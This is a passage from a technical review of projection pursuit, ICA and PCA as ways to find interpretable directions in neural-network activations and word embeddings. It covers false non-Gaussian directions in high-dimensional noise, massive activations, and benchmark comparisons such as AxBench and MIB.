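This is $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns, so it has a solution. The shortest solution has a squared length of about $\mu_2/(\gamma - 1)$, where $\mu_2$ is the average of the $a_i^2$. If that is below 1, we can bring $w$ up to unit length by adding a vector perpendicular to all the data points, which leaves every projection unchanged. The projected noise then has whatever pattern we chose, including two neat clusters.

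When there are fewer dimensions than points, we can still solve the equations for a subset of $d/L$ points, for some $L > 1$. The remaining points stay Gaussian. The table gives the full results for distributions with mean zero.

| Ratio $\gamma = d/n$ as both grow | What some direction in pure noise can look like |
|---|---|
| Grows without limit | Any distribution |
| Settles above 1 | Any distribution with variance below $\gamma - 1$, and none with variance above $(1 + \sqrt\gamma)^2$ |
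| Settles at 1 | A mixture, with a share $1/L$ of the points following any distribution with variance below $L - 1$ and the rest Gaussian; other shapes depend on how the ratio approaches 1 |
| Settles below 1 | The same mixture with a share $\gamma/L$; nothing whose cumulative distribution differs from the Gaussian's by more than a constant times $\sqrt{\gamma \ln(1/\gamma)}$ |
| Shrinks to zero | Only a Gaussian |

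The better explanation for the apparent conflict is that the Gaussian result describes most directions, while arbitrary patterns appear in some directions. Radojicic, Nordhausen and Virta (2021), in *Kurtosis-Based Projection Pursuit for Matrix-Valued Data*, instead attribute it to the difference between a limit, where the Gaussian result holds, and finite samples, where arbitrary patterns appear. But the results in the table are limits too.

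Cui and Zhou take the first row to mean that if cell types differ in their gene activity, some projection will display the clusters. This is true, but some projection of pure noise would display equally good clusters. One of their seven tables has 253 cells and 3,576 genes, about 14 times as many genes as cells, so clear clusters in a projection of that table would be weak evidence that the cell types differ.

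Bickel and colleagues found that this problem can be avoided by restricting the direction to a small number of the original coordinates, compared with $n$. All such projections of the noise then look Gaussian at any fixed ratio. The sparse coefficients in Morton's thesis on interpretable projection pursuit therefore have a statistical benefit separate from readability. The restriction could be useful for MLP neurons, but the residual stream's axes are arbitrary, so there it would exclude most real feature directions along with the false ones.

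A million activations in 768 dimensions have a ratio of 0.0008, which is close to the last row of the table. This is only partly reassuring, because the table describes the overall shape of the projected data, and a handful of points can dominate an average of fourth powers without visibly changing that shape.

### What an efficient search can reach

A misleading direction may exist even if no practical algorithm can find it. *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit* (Zhou and Montanari, 2022) proves outer bounds on the set of distributions that projections of Gaussian noise can have when $n/d$ converges to a constant. The exact set is still unknown. *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) determines exactly which distributions in that set a broad class of efficient algorithms can find.

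The class consists of algorithms whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the data, where the multiple doesn't grow with the dimension. It includes many gradient-based methods.

Their answer is easiest to picture if we ignore the signs of the projected values. Each projected value can be thought of as the final position of a particle that starts at zero and jitters at random for one unit of time. Left alone, the particles end up with a Gaussian distribution. An algorithm can, in effect, speed up or slow down each particle depending on its path so far. For example, slowing the particles near +1 or −1 helps to build two clumps. At every moment, the average squared deviation from normal speed can be at most $d/n$. A distribution is reachable if speed changes within this limit can produce it or get arbitrarily close to it. When signs matter, the algorithm can also push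 particles in one direction, and the pushes count towards the same limit.

Adding up the deviations over time gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{d/n}$ on the root-mean-square displacement between a reachable set of sizes and a Gaussian one. For $n = 10^6$ activations in $d = 768$ dimensions, the bound is 0.028.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a projection suggests real structure exactly when its distribution lies outside the reachable set. This standard is stricter than non-Gaussianity, but a real feature can have a distribution inside the set, and then it can't be distinguished from noise by shape alone. The theorem also assumes independent Gaussian data, so activations that vary in length could fall outside the set without having any special direction. Their result on maximising an index covers only bounded functions, so it doesn't apply to kurtosis.

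### One data point and the choice of index

Kurtosis is vulnerable in a way that is easy to calculate. Take Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction, and let $w$ point straight at one data point. That point has a squared length of about $d$, so its projection is about $\sqrt d$, or 28 in 768 dimensions. The other points played no part in choosing $w$, so their projections are ordinary Gaussian values with an average fourth power of 3. Therefore

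$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i^4 \approx 3 + \frac{d^2}{n}$$

The variance rises by only $d/n$, so the measured excess kurtosis is about $d^2/n$. With a million activations, it is 0.6 at $d = 768$ and 5.3 at $d = 2{,}304$, the width of Gemma-2-2B. Every point in the sample has one such direction. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) reports the effect in simulated data with 256 dimensions, where the direction of the largest observation had a measured excess kurtosis of 88, although the true value was zero.

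The same point barely affects a log cosh average, adding only about $\sqrt d/n$ directly. Whitening has a slightly larger effect, because the point accounts for $d/n$ of the variance and the other values shrink to compensate.

Log cosh is still susceptible to noise. Pushing one point out by $\sqrt d$ uses up the whole displacement allowance of $\sqrt{d/n}$, but a search can also spread the allowance over all the points, moving each one slightly in whichever direction improves the index. For log cosh, spreading the allowance is much more effective. The table shows the size of both effects for a million activations. The last column is a rough upper limit that follows from the allowance.

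| Dimensions | Excess kurtosis towards one point | Change in log cosh average towards one point | Largest change in log cosh average from any search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.6 | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| 2,304 | 5.3 | 0.0007 | 0.009 |
| Laplace variable, for comparison | 3 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

At 768 dimensions, noise can produce about a fifth of a Laplace variable's departure from the Gaussian as measured by kurtosis, and up to about a seventh as measured by log cosh, so the two indices are similarly sensitive to noise. At 2,304 dimensions, noise can depart from the Gaussian far more than a Laplace variable does on kurtosis, but at most a quarter as much on log cosh. The choice of index therefore matters more in wider models.

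Superposition makes this a practical problem. In the example with 6,144 features in 768 dimensions, features present on 0.1 percent of inputs had an excess kurtosis of 38, far more than noise could produce in a million activations. Features present on 10 percent of inputs had an excess kurtosis of 0.34, less than the 0.6 that any single data point can contribute. They would change the log cosh average by about 0.005, no more than noise could. With ten million activations, the noise would fall to about 0.06 for kurtosis and 0.0015 for log cosh, and these features would exceed it on either index.

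A feature present on one token in a million would appear about once in a sample of about a million tokens. Without more data, no index could distinguish its direction from that of an ordinary data point.

### Tokens from the same document

These calculations treat the activations as independent, but tokens from one document share a topic, an author and often a format. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a component shared by all tokens in a document supplies 10 percent of the variance in every direction. In 768 dimensions, projecting onto one document's shared component puts its 1,000 tokens about 9 standard deviations from the mean, all on the same side. The measured excess kurtosis is then about 5 instead of 0.6, as if the sample had only about 120,000 independent activations.

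Such a direction does reflect something about that document, but it is a poor candidate for a general feature. Still, a person reading its top examples would see 1,000 similar pieces of text and probably find a label for them.

### Searching for clusters in simulated noise

Grozavescu and Girolami studied a simpler problem, in which the data come from two equally common Gaussian groups with different centres. The groups differ only within a small signal subspace, and all other dimensions contain Gaussian noise. Their method searches for the direction with the lowest kurtosis, because two equal groups give a flat or two-humped projection with negative excess kurtosis.

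They prove that when $n$ is even and there are at least $n - 1$ noise dimensions, some direction made entirely of noise has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. If the signal subspace has at most $n - 2$ dimensions, no direction within it reaches −2. A direction with no information about the groups therefore scores best on the index.

The problem starts well before that point. In simulations on pure noise with $m$ dimensions, searches found directions with an excess kurtosis of about

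$$-6.4\,\sqrt{m/n}$$

In the main simulation, the true direction had an excess kurtosis of −0.23. By this formula, noise can match that value until there are about 770 data points per noise dimension, or nearly 600,000 points for 768 dimensions. The figure for 768 dimensions is an extrapolation, because the simulations used at most 252 dimensions and 25,600 points. The simulation data also fitted almost as well if the number of points needed grew much more slowly with dimension.

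One remedy is to search a smaller space. If the signal subspace is known, restricting the search to it removes the noise directions and loses nothing, because mixing noise into a direction can only bring its true kurtosis closer to zero. If it isn't known, PCA can estimate it, as Jones and Sibson recommended for large problems. Grozavescu and Girolami compared the difficulty of the two steps by varying the gain, which is how strongly the difference between the groups appears in the data.

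At low gain $\varsigma$, the difference adds variance in proportion to $\varsigma^2$ but excess kurtosis in proportion to $\varsigma^4$. Sampling error is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ for PCA, which has to look at all $d$ dimensions, and $\sqrt{s/n}$ for a kurtosis search of an $s$-dimensional subspace. Setting signal equal to error gives the smallest gain at which each should work:

$$\varsigma_{\text{PCA}} \propto \left(\frac dn\right)^{1/4}, \qquad \varsigma_{\text{kurtosis}} \propto \left(\frac sn\right)^{1/8}$$

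With $s$ fixed, the kurtosis threshold divided by the PCA threshold should therefore grow as $(n/d^2)^{1/8}$. The measured exponent was 0.156, with a 95 percent interval from 0.118 to 0.174, which includes the predicted 0.125. Some of the measured thresholds show the pattern:

| Dimensions | Data points | PCA threshold | Kurtosis threshold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 2.20 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
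| 128 | 4,096 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 128 | 262,144 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 1.57 |
| 32 | 262,144 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 2.26 |

The theory predicted the effect of the searched space's size much less accurately, underestimating how much extra dimensions hurt the search. The kurtosis threshold grew as $s^{0.325}$ instead of the predicted $s^{0.125}$, so going from 2 to 32 searched dimensions raised it by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 1.4. The tested range was too small to tell whether the growth follows a power law.

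The kurtosis search started with the correct subspace, while PCA had to find it, so the table doesn't show that projection pursuit is better when data are scarce. The point where the two thresholds cross also varies widely. It was at $n \approx 0.6\,d^2$ when success meant coming within 15 degrees, at $1.2\,d^2$ for 10 degrees, and at $0.006\,d^2$ when the difference between the groups was the largest source of variance. Judging success by the error in assigning points to groups largely removed the scaling. PCA also benefits from a whitening step that uses the known noise covariance and leaves the signal's extra variance in place. The noise covariance is unknown for a language model, and whitening by the total covariance, as FastICA does, would remove PCA's signal.

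### Why held-out data don't repair the search

Grozavescu and Girolami then added up to 240 coordinates of pure noise to a 16-dimensional problem, which doesn't affect how well the groups can be told apart in principle. They searched for a direction on one part of the data and measured its kurtosis on another.

The unrestricted search failed on held-out data, where kurtosis stayed near zero. When the search was restricted to the signal subspace, held-out kurtosis approached the true value. With more noise coordinates, the unrestricted search returned directions almost perpendicular to the right one.

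Held-out data could not fix this. With 800 held-out points, a false direction could still score better than the true one by chance. With 12,800, the held-out kurtosis correctly ranked the true direction first, but the search had never found it. Doubling the data left the unrestricted direction largely unchanged. In a separate check, raising the number of random starts from 6 to 96 made almost no difference to the error. The search was optimizing the index correctly, but the measured index was better for a false direction than for the true one.

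Sparse features have positive excess kurtosis, so these results don't apply to them directly. Radojicic and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb that minimising kurtosis finds clusters of similar size and maximising it finds outliers. In high-dimensional noise, every data point is an outlier along its own direction, so a search for high kurtosis also has the single-point problem. With a million activations, the single-point value $d^2/n$ exceeds $6.4\sqrt{d/n}$ above about 340 dimensions, and most language models are wider than that. But although excess kurtosis can't fall below −2, it has no comparably low upper limit, so a rare, strong feature can stand out from the noise far more than two equal clusters can.

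### Checking a direction

The first check is to find directions on one set of documents and recompute their index on another, using the mean and whitening matrix from the first set. A direction that pointed at a single activation will fall back to the value for a typical direction. The split should be by document, because a direction specific to one document would look real if both sets contained tokens from that document. For a direction fixed in advance, the standard error of the excess kurtosis of Gaussian data is $\sqrt{24/n}$, or about 0.005 for a million independent values, so the analyst can detect quite small effects in held-out data. A real feature can still fail this check if it is so rare that the second set hardly contains it.

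Next, the analyst needs to know how high the index would go on data without structure. This can be estimated with Gaussian surrogates, which are artificial datasets with the same number of points, mean and covariance as the activations. The analyst runs the whole procedure on each surrogate, including any PCA step and the same number of random starts, and compares its best score with the score of the direction found in the activations. With 20 surrogates, noise would beat all of their best scores about one time in 21. Matching the covariance matters most when PCA discards some components before the search, because PCA then keeps the same number of directions, with similar variances, in the surrogates as in the activations. If the data are only fully whitened, the original covariance has no effect and standard Gaussian noise is enough.

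A plain surrogate gives too low a threshold if the activations vary in length, because by Dümbgen and Zerial's result even typical directions will then have heavy tails. One fix is to give each whitened surrogate vector a random direction and the length of a real whitened activation. Adding a component shared by all tokens in a document would account for the dependence between them.

Finally, the analyst should repeat the fit from new random starts and on new documents. New starts on the same data show whether the search reliably reaches the same maxima, but it may reach a false maximum every time. New documents can rule out a false maximum, because a direction that depends on one activation won't reappear. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so a match above 0.9 is too high to be chance. This check matters more for FastICA than for a one-unit search,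 because FastICA will fill its remaining directions with noise if there are fewer real features than directions.

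## Observations of what PCA finds in activations

The directions PCA finds in a trained network depend heavily on which activations it is applied to. When a language model processes ordinary text, the first component of its activations usually reflects how transformers route attention and has little to do with the text's meaning. The first component can be a concept's direction if the activations come from prompts that differ mainly in that concept.

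### One component with most of the variance

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component explained 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance of the residual stream at the middle layer of ten open language models, depending on the model.

The cause is *massive activations*, which are enormous values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. According to *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), these tokens always include the first token of the text, and their activation vectors are ten to a hundred times as long as any other token's. Early MLP layers write these values. Later attention heads direct much of their attention to the same tokens, which researchers call attention sinks.

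Even a few such tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose one token in 100 has an activation 50 times as long as the rest, always in the same direction. These tokens contribute about 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or 25 times as much variance as everything else combined, so their direction accounts for 96 percent of the total.

The dominant first component develops during training. In Pythia-160M, the first component explains 5 percent of the variance at the embedding, 87 to 93 percent from layer 3 to layer 8, and 6 percent after the final normalization. In untrained copies, it never explains more than about 5 percent.

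Delisle and Tan also recomputed the first component without the first token of each text and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when they replaced the component with a constant. The table gives the results for six models.

| Model | Share of variance, all tokens | Share without first tokens | Rise in loss, component set to its overall average | Rise in loss, set to its average at that position |
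|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 5.87 | 1.86 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the component does little more than mark the first token. It almost disappears when that token is left out, and its average value at each position works as well as its real value. Gemma is similar, but the component's share falls to 15 percent only when the special tokens are left out too. In the Pythia models and Qwen, other tokens also have massive activations, and the exact values matter more.

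The component therefore passes one test for a feature, since changing it affects the output. Removing a random direction raised the loss by no more than 0.013 in any of these models. But the component contains almost no information about meaning. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers to recognise sentiment, emotion and news topics in eight models. The classifiers averaged 79 to 86 percent accuracy with the whole activation, but only 38 to 40 percent with the first component alone. Removing the component from the activation changed the accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

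Projection pursuit would probably return this direction too, because the excess kurtosis along it is roughly 90 in the example with one long token in 100. The advantage of projection pursuit here is its whitening step, which stops the massive activations from dominating the other directions. Without whitening, the massive activations account for an average of 99.9 percent of the variance along a randomly chosen direction in Qwen.

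The first principal component can also make the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) less reproducible. In the seven models where the problem was clearest, only 4 to 39.5 percent of an SAE's 50 most important features reappeared when Delisle and Tan retrained it from a different random start. When they removed the first component before training and added it back afterwards, 73 to 99.5 percent reappeared. So it can be useful to find the first component and remove it, even when it isn't worth interpreting.

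### Token frequency and position

Before researchers described massive activations, they noticed unusual coordinates in the residual stream and called them *outlier dimensions*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the size of these dimensions' values correlates strongly with how often a token appeared in training, and that removing the dimensions significantly harms performance.

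*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied outlier dimensions in the last layer, which take extreme values there on most inputs rather than on only a few tokens. These dimensions push the model towards predicting common words, and the other dimensions can outweigh them when a rarer word is needed. An outlier dimension can have very large values without affecting PCA much if those values vary little across inputs, because PCA subtracts the mean.

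Token frequency and position are easy to read from activations, but mostly not from the first principal component. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that the size of this component had a rank correlation of about 0.54 with token frequency, and that its correlation with the activation vector's length was above 0.999. In linear fits to the logarithm of token frequency, the first component explained at most 1.4 percent of the variance in any of eight models, while the rest of the activation explained at least 91 percent. For position, the first component explained 17 to 26 percent and the rest explained 68 to 95 percent.

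### Why rare features rank low

A single giant component moves every other feature down only one place in the ranking, but it is a bigger problem for the usual rule of keeping enough components to explain a set share of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a 99 percent threshold would keep only one component. Explained variance also overstates how well SAEs reconstruct activations. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left a third of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

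Rare features would rank low in PCA even without the massive activations, because a feature's variance shrinks with its frequency. In a layer with 768 dimensions, an average direction carries 1/768, or 0.13 percent, of the variance excluding the massive activations. Suppose a strong feature is present on one token in 10,000, where its strength is half the length of a typical activation. It adds only 0.0001 × 0.5², or 0.0025 percent, of that variance, which is about a fiftieth of what an average direction carries.

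If nothing else shared its direction, this feature would come near the bottom of the list of principal components. Under superposition, it is unlikely to have its own component at any rank.

### Leading components of an image network

The best evidence that people can interpret principal components comes from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared its leading components with its highest-variance neurons. For each direction, they chose points spaced from one end to the other and found real image patches whose activations were closest to each point. The patches, lined up in order, show what changes along the direction.

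Twenty-two people then saw two versions of each line-up, one in the right order and one shuffled, and chose which changed coherently from left to right. Someone guessing would be right half the time. On average, people did better with components than with neurons at every layer, and the difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

The principal components also accounted for more of each layer's variance than the same number of neurons did. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80 percent of the variance, while the same share required 2,782 neurons. PCA necessarily does better on this measure because it picks the directions that maximise variance. A fairer test was to remove directions one after another and measure the network's accuracy. In most layers, accuracy fell more when the highest-variance components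 were removed than when the highest-variance neurons were.

This is a success for PCA, but a limited one. It is easier to see that a row of images changes smoothly than to say what the direction represents, and a smooth change could involve several properties at once. The study also provides little evidence about rare features, because both the components and the neurons were selected by variance.

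*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many distinct visual concepts matched single neurons in a layer of AlexNet. The count fell by 80 percent when the neurons were replaced with randomly rotated directions. So the components in Dey and colleagues' study beat neurons, which were already much more interpretable than random directions.

Requiring directions to be at right angles to each other may still limit PCA in image networks. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), an earlier paper by the same group, tested PCA and ICA on an artificial bank of edge filters with three known properties. ICA found all three, while PCA missed the angle of the edges.

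### PCA on contrasting prompts

Researchers can also choose the data so that the concept they want has high variance. If a concept is present on 0.1 percent of ordinary tokens, its variance is about $0.001\,s^2$, where $s$ is its strength. If half the prompts in the chosen dataset contain it, the variance is $0.25\,s^2$, or about 250 times as much. Pairing each prompt with a near-copy that lacks the concept helps further, because most other properties are the same in both and cancel.

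*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, describes two versions of the method. Let $\delta_k$ be the activation for the positive prompt in pair $k$ minus the activation for the negative one. Let $m$ be the average of these differences and $C$ their covariance. The first version subtracts each pair's midpoint, which leaves two points at $\pm\delta_k/2$. These points have mean zero, so their covariance is

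$$\tfrac14\left(m m^\top + C\right)$$

The first component lies close to $m$, the average effect of the concept, if $\|m\|^2$ is well above the largest variance in $C$, which describes how that effect varies from pair to pair.

The second version runs PCA on the $\delta_k$ themselves. If every difference runs from negative to positive, a standard PCA program first subtracts $m$, leaving $C$, which contains only the variation between pairs. To recover the concept, one can skip the subtraction or randomize which prompt in each pair is subtracted from the other. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so EasySteer flips the direction if the positive prompts don't score higher on average.

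When the labels are available, the average difference $m$ is an obvious alternative to the first principal component. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes both methods and uses $m$ because it is simpler. PCA is more useful when there are many categories and nobody knows in advance how they differ.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) ran PCA on 171 vectors from a Gemma model, one for each emotion. The first component accounted for 26.7 percent of the variance and ranged from words like "optimistic" and "cheerful" to "terrified" and "hysterical". The second accounted for 13.4 percent and separated agitated emotions from calm ones. These components correspond to valence and arousal, the two main axes psychologists use to describe emotions.

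The first principal component of emotion vectors seems fairly robust. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) examined 21 sets of emotion vectors and found a median correlation of 0.90 between the first component and human ratings of valence. The correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.98, and each set contained only six emotions. The second component agreed less consistently with human ratings of arousal.

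### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied PCA to activations from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as they played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 responses. Another language model filtered out responses that didn't fit the role. The paper then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in the remaining responses, separately for partial and full performances of each role. This produced 377 to 463 vectors for PCA, depending on the model.

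The first component ran from fantastical characters to roles like evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The order of the roles along it was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues also located each model's default persona, the helpful assistant, which they had not included among the roles. With each component scaled so that the most extreme roles were at 0 and 1, the default persona was within 0.03 of one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from both ends of each of the next nine.

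To test this reading, they subtracted the average activation over fully played roles from the default assistant's average. The resulting direction had a cosine above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of each model. That is far too high to be chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but a cosine of 0.71 is still an angle of about 45 degrees. When they pushed activations away from the assistant end of this direction, the models took on other identities more readily. Pushing activations along the first component worked about equally well.

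Averaging the activations for each persona probably accounts for much of this result. It removes most of the variation due to individual words, and it gives the ghost persona the same weight as the consultant persona, though ghosts are much rarer in real conversations. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance.

Later components were less clear. The second looked like a contrast between collective and individual characters in Qwen and Llama, but between informal and systematic ones in Gemma. Lu and colleagues put question marks after their labels for the third. They recommend that anyone repeating the work use the difference of averages, because the first component may not match the assistant direction in every model.

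### Concept detection and steering in AxBench

PCA looks less effective in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested methods on 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. The detection score is the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated the altered model's output from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept while remaining fluent and following instructions.

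| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the averages of positive and negative examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on normalised differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA on positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

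PCA detected concepts better than chance, which Wu and colleagues call impressive for an unsupervised method. But it did much worse than the difference of means, which is just as simple and also uses a single vector. The concepts clearly had usable directions, but these usually weren't the directions of greatest variance.

PCA's poor result in Wu and colleagues' work more likely came from using the activations of individual tokens than from subtracting the mean. Those activations vary for many reasons unrelated to the concept. Lu and colleagues averaged over whole sets of responses, which removes most of that variation. Subtracting the mean removes whatever the examples share, including much of the concept itself if every example contains it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they also used the negative examples.

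The comparison with SAEs is less certain, because the unsupervised SAE score depends on the quality of the feature descriptions and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

### Locating variables in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that hold a single variable from a hypothesis about how a model computes its answer. For example, a model may answer a multiple-choice question by first working out the position of the right option and then looking up its letter. To test whether a set of directions holds the position and nothing else, they ran the model on one question, replaced its values along those directions with values from another question, and checked whether the answer changed as the hypothesis predicted.

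Three methods used labelled examples to select from a fixed set of directions: the original coordinates, principal components or SAE features. A fourth, distributed alignment search (DAS), used the labels to learn new directions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers.

| Variable | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
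| Science questions: answer letter | 82 | 78 | 70 | 88 |
| Science questions: answer position | 63 | 64 | 54 | 76 |
| Colour questions: answer letter | 84 | 57 | 73 | 95 |
| Colour questions: answer position | 63 | 52 | 51 | 77 |
| Addition: whether to carry the one | 33 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| A city's continent | 66 | 63 | 64 | 75 |
| A city's country | 53 | 47 | 49 | 57 |
| A city's language | 54 | 50 | 53 | 62 |

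When the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B are included, principal components beat the original coordinates in only 2 of 18 comparisons. They beat SAE features in 5 of 16 and tied in one. They beat SAE features by 8 to 17 points on the science questions but were often much worse on the colour questions. This may be partly because the colour task had only about 100 training examples, and PCA can't return more components than it has activations to learn from.

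These scores are more favorable to PCA than AxBench's because the method could combine any number of components, including low-variance ones. They show that a selection of components can encode a variable about as well as a selection of coordinates, which is a much weaker result than finding one component per concept. The scores also don't depend on whether anyone could describe the individual directions.

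Variance may work better within regions of activation space than across the whole space. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the space into regions and fits separate directions of variation in each. On the colour questions, this method beat SAE features by up to 15 points, and it also beat ordinary PCA on Gemma. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods also substantially improved results on the benchmark.

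### When variance is a good guide

PCA will put a concept first if the variance it adds is well above the variance that everything else produces in any direction. Contrasting prompts make the concept common, and pairing or averaging reduces the variance from other sources. Ordinary text has neither advantage, and massive activations add more variance in one direction than almost any concept does.

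Variance is also a good guide when the network has little to represent. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) trained small transformers on sequences from a simple random process with hidden states. In six of eight cases, three principal components explained over 90 percent of the variance in the residual stream. Large language models trained on ordinary text are unlikely to be that simple.

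Even in a well-designed dataset, the leading component is usually more trustworthy than the ones after it. The second and third components of the Gemma emotion vectors explained 13.4 and 11.6 percent of the variance, close enough for the rotation ambiguity to matter. In the study that the Gemma work replicated, arousal was a mixture of the second and third components, and the mixture changed from layer to layer.

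## People reading non-Gaussian directions in embeddings and language models

Researchers tried ICA on word embeddings before anyone got it to run reliably on language-model activations. A word embedding is a vector for a word, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, so we can easily label a direction by sorting the vocabulary by its projection onto that direction and reading the words at the top.

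### Principal and independent components of word embeddings

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, trained 300-dimensional embeddings on 17 million words of English and ran FastICA on them with the log cosh index. They also whitened the principal components, so the ICA and PCA results were rotations of the same cloud of points. The cloud has long spikes, and the independent components lie along them. The cloud looks much rounder when plotted along the principal components, except for the first few components, which mostly follow word frequency. The ICA directions were far less Gaussian than the PCA ones on skewness, kurtosis and two other measures, but this only shows that FastICA found the kind of directions it is designed to find.

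The top words are better evidence for ICA. One component had "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" near the top, and another had "cars" and "ferrari". "Ferrari" was also high on a component for Italian things, and "sushi" was high on the ones for food and for Japan. To test how few components can represent a word, Yamagiwa and colleagues set all but each word's largest values to zero and reran standard tests. On analogies between common countries and their capitals, keeping 10 values per word gave 90 percent accuracy with ICA and 37 percent with PCA. With all 300 values, both reached 97 percent.

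They also scored how well the top words of a component belong together. For each component they took its top five words and added an intruder, a word that is low on this component but high on another. The score is the average distance from the intruder to the five words, divided by the average distance among the five.

| Directions | Score |
|---|---|
| Original coordinates, rescaled by whitening | 1.04 |
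| PCA | 1.13 |
| Varimax | 1.26 |
| ICA | 1.57 |

The test uses the same whitened distances for all four sets of directions, so the sets differ only in which words rank highest. But nobody read the words, and the score is partly circular. Words that share a large value on one component are closer together for that reason alone, so a component with a long tail tends to score well whatever its words mean.

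The varimax row is more interesting than it looks. Varimax is an old method from factor analysis, and its close relative quartimax gave the same score. Quartimax rotates the data to minimise the sum, over all words $i$ and pairs of components, of $y_{ij}^2\,y_{ik}^2$. For one word,

$$\sum_{j \ne k} y_{ij}^2\,y_{ik}^2 = \Big(\sum_j y_{ij}^2\Big)^2 - \sum_j y_{ij}^4$$

The first term on the right is the square of the word's squared length, which no rotation can change. Minimising the left-hand side therefore maximises the sum of the fourth powers. On whitened data, this means searching for the perpendicular directions with the greatest total kurtosis. The table therefore compares two projection indices on the same embeddings, and log cosh did much better than kurtosis. This may be because a few extreme words have more influence on kurtosis, but it may also be because one optimiser reached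 a better solution than the other.

ICA components also agree across languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on 50,000 words in each of seven languages and used a dictionary to pair the components whose values agreed best on translated words. The paired ICA components matched well, and included components for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. PCA components matched much less well. When the paired components were used to translate from English, the top answer was right 19 percent of the time with ICA and 1 percent with PCA, compared with 85 percent for methods trained on pairs of words.

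PCA's rotation ambiguity would explain why it failed here. ICA runs on separate corpora agree, which is also good evidence that the directions aren't sampling noise. The median excess kurtosis of a component ranged from 12 for Chinese to 30 for English, while a single word could produce only about 2 at this sample size.

The method also worked on BERT, an early transformer language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Yamagiwa and colleagues fitted ICA to 100,000 of these vectors and found a component for ships and the sea. Two uses of "shore" to mean the coast scored high on it, while a use in the phrase "shore up" scored nearly zero.

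### Word-intruder tests with people

In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2024) gave the intruder test to three people. They trained 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings on a corpus of mostly news and parliamentary text. Each test showed the four most extreme words at one end of a component and one word from another component, and the person had to pick the odd one out. They tested both ends of every component, for 1,024 tests per set of directions. They then gave similar tests to two language models. The table shows how often each found the intruder.

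| Directions | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec coordinates | 31% | 28% | 27% |
| Principal components | not tested | 27% | not tested |
| Independent components | 42% | 46% | 51% |

PCA's result therefore comes from GPT-3.5 alone. The percentages for people and models aren't directly comparable, because a model had to find the intruder in at least three of five orderings of the same words. But ICA scored higher than the word2vec coordinates with every judge. All three people picked the right intruder in 19 percent of the ICA tests and 9 percent of the word2vec tests.

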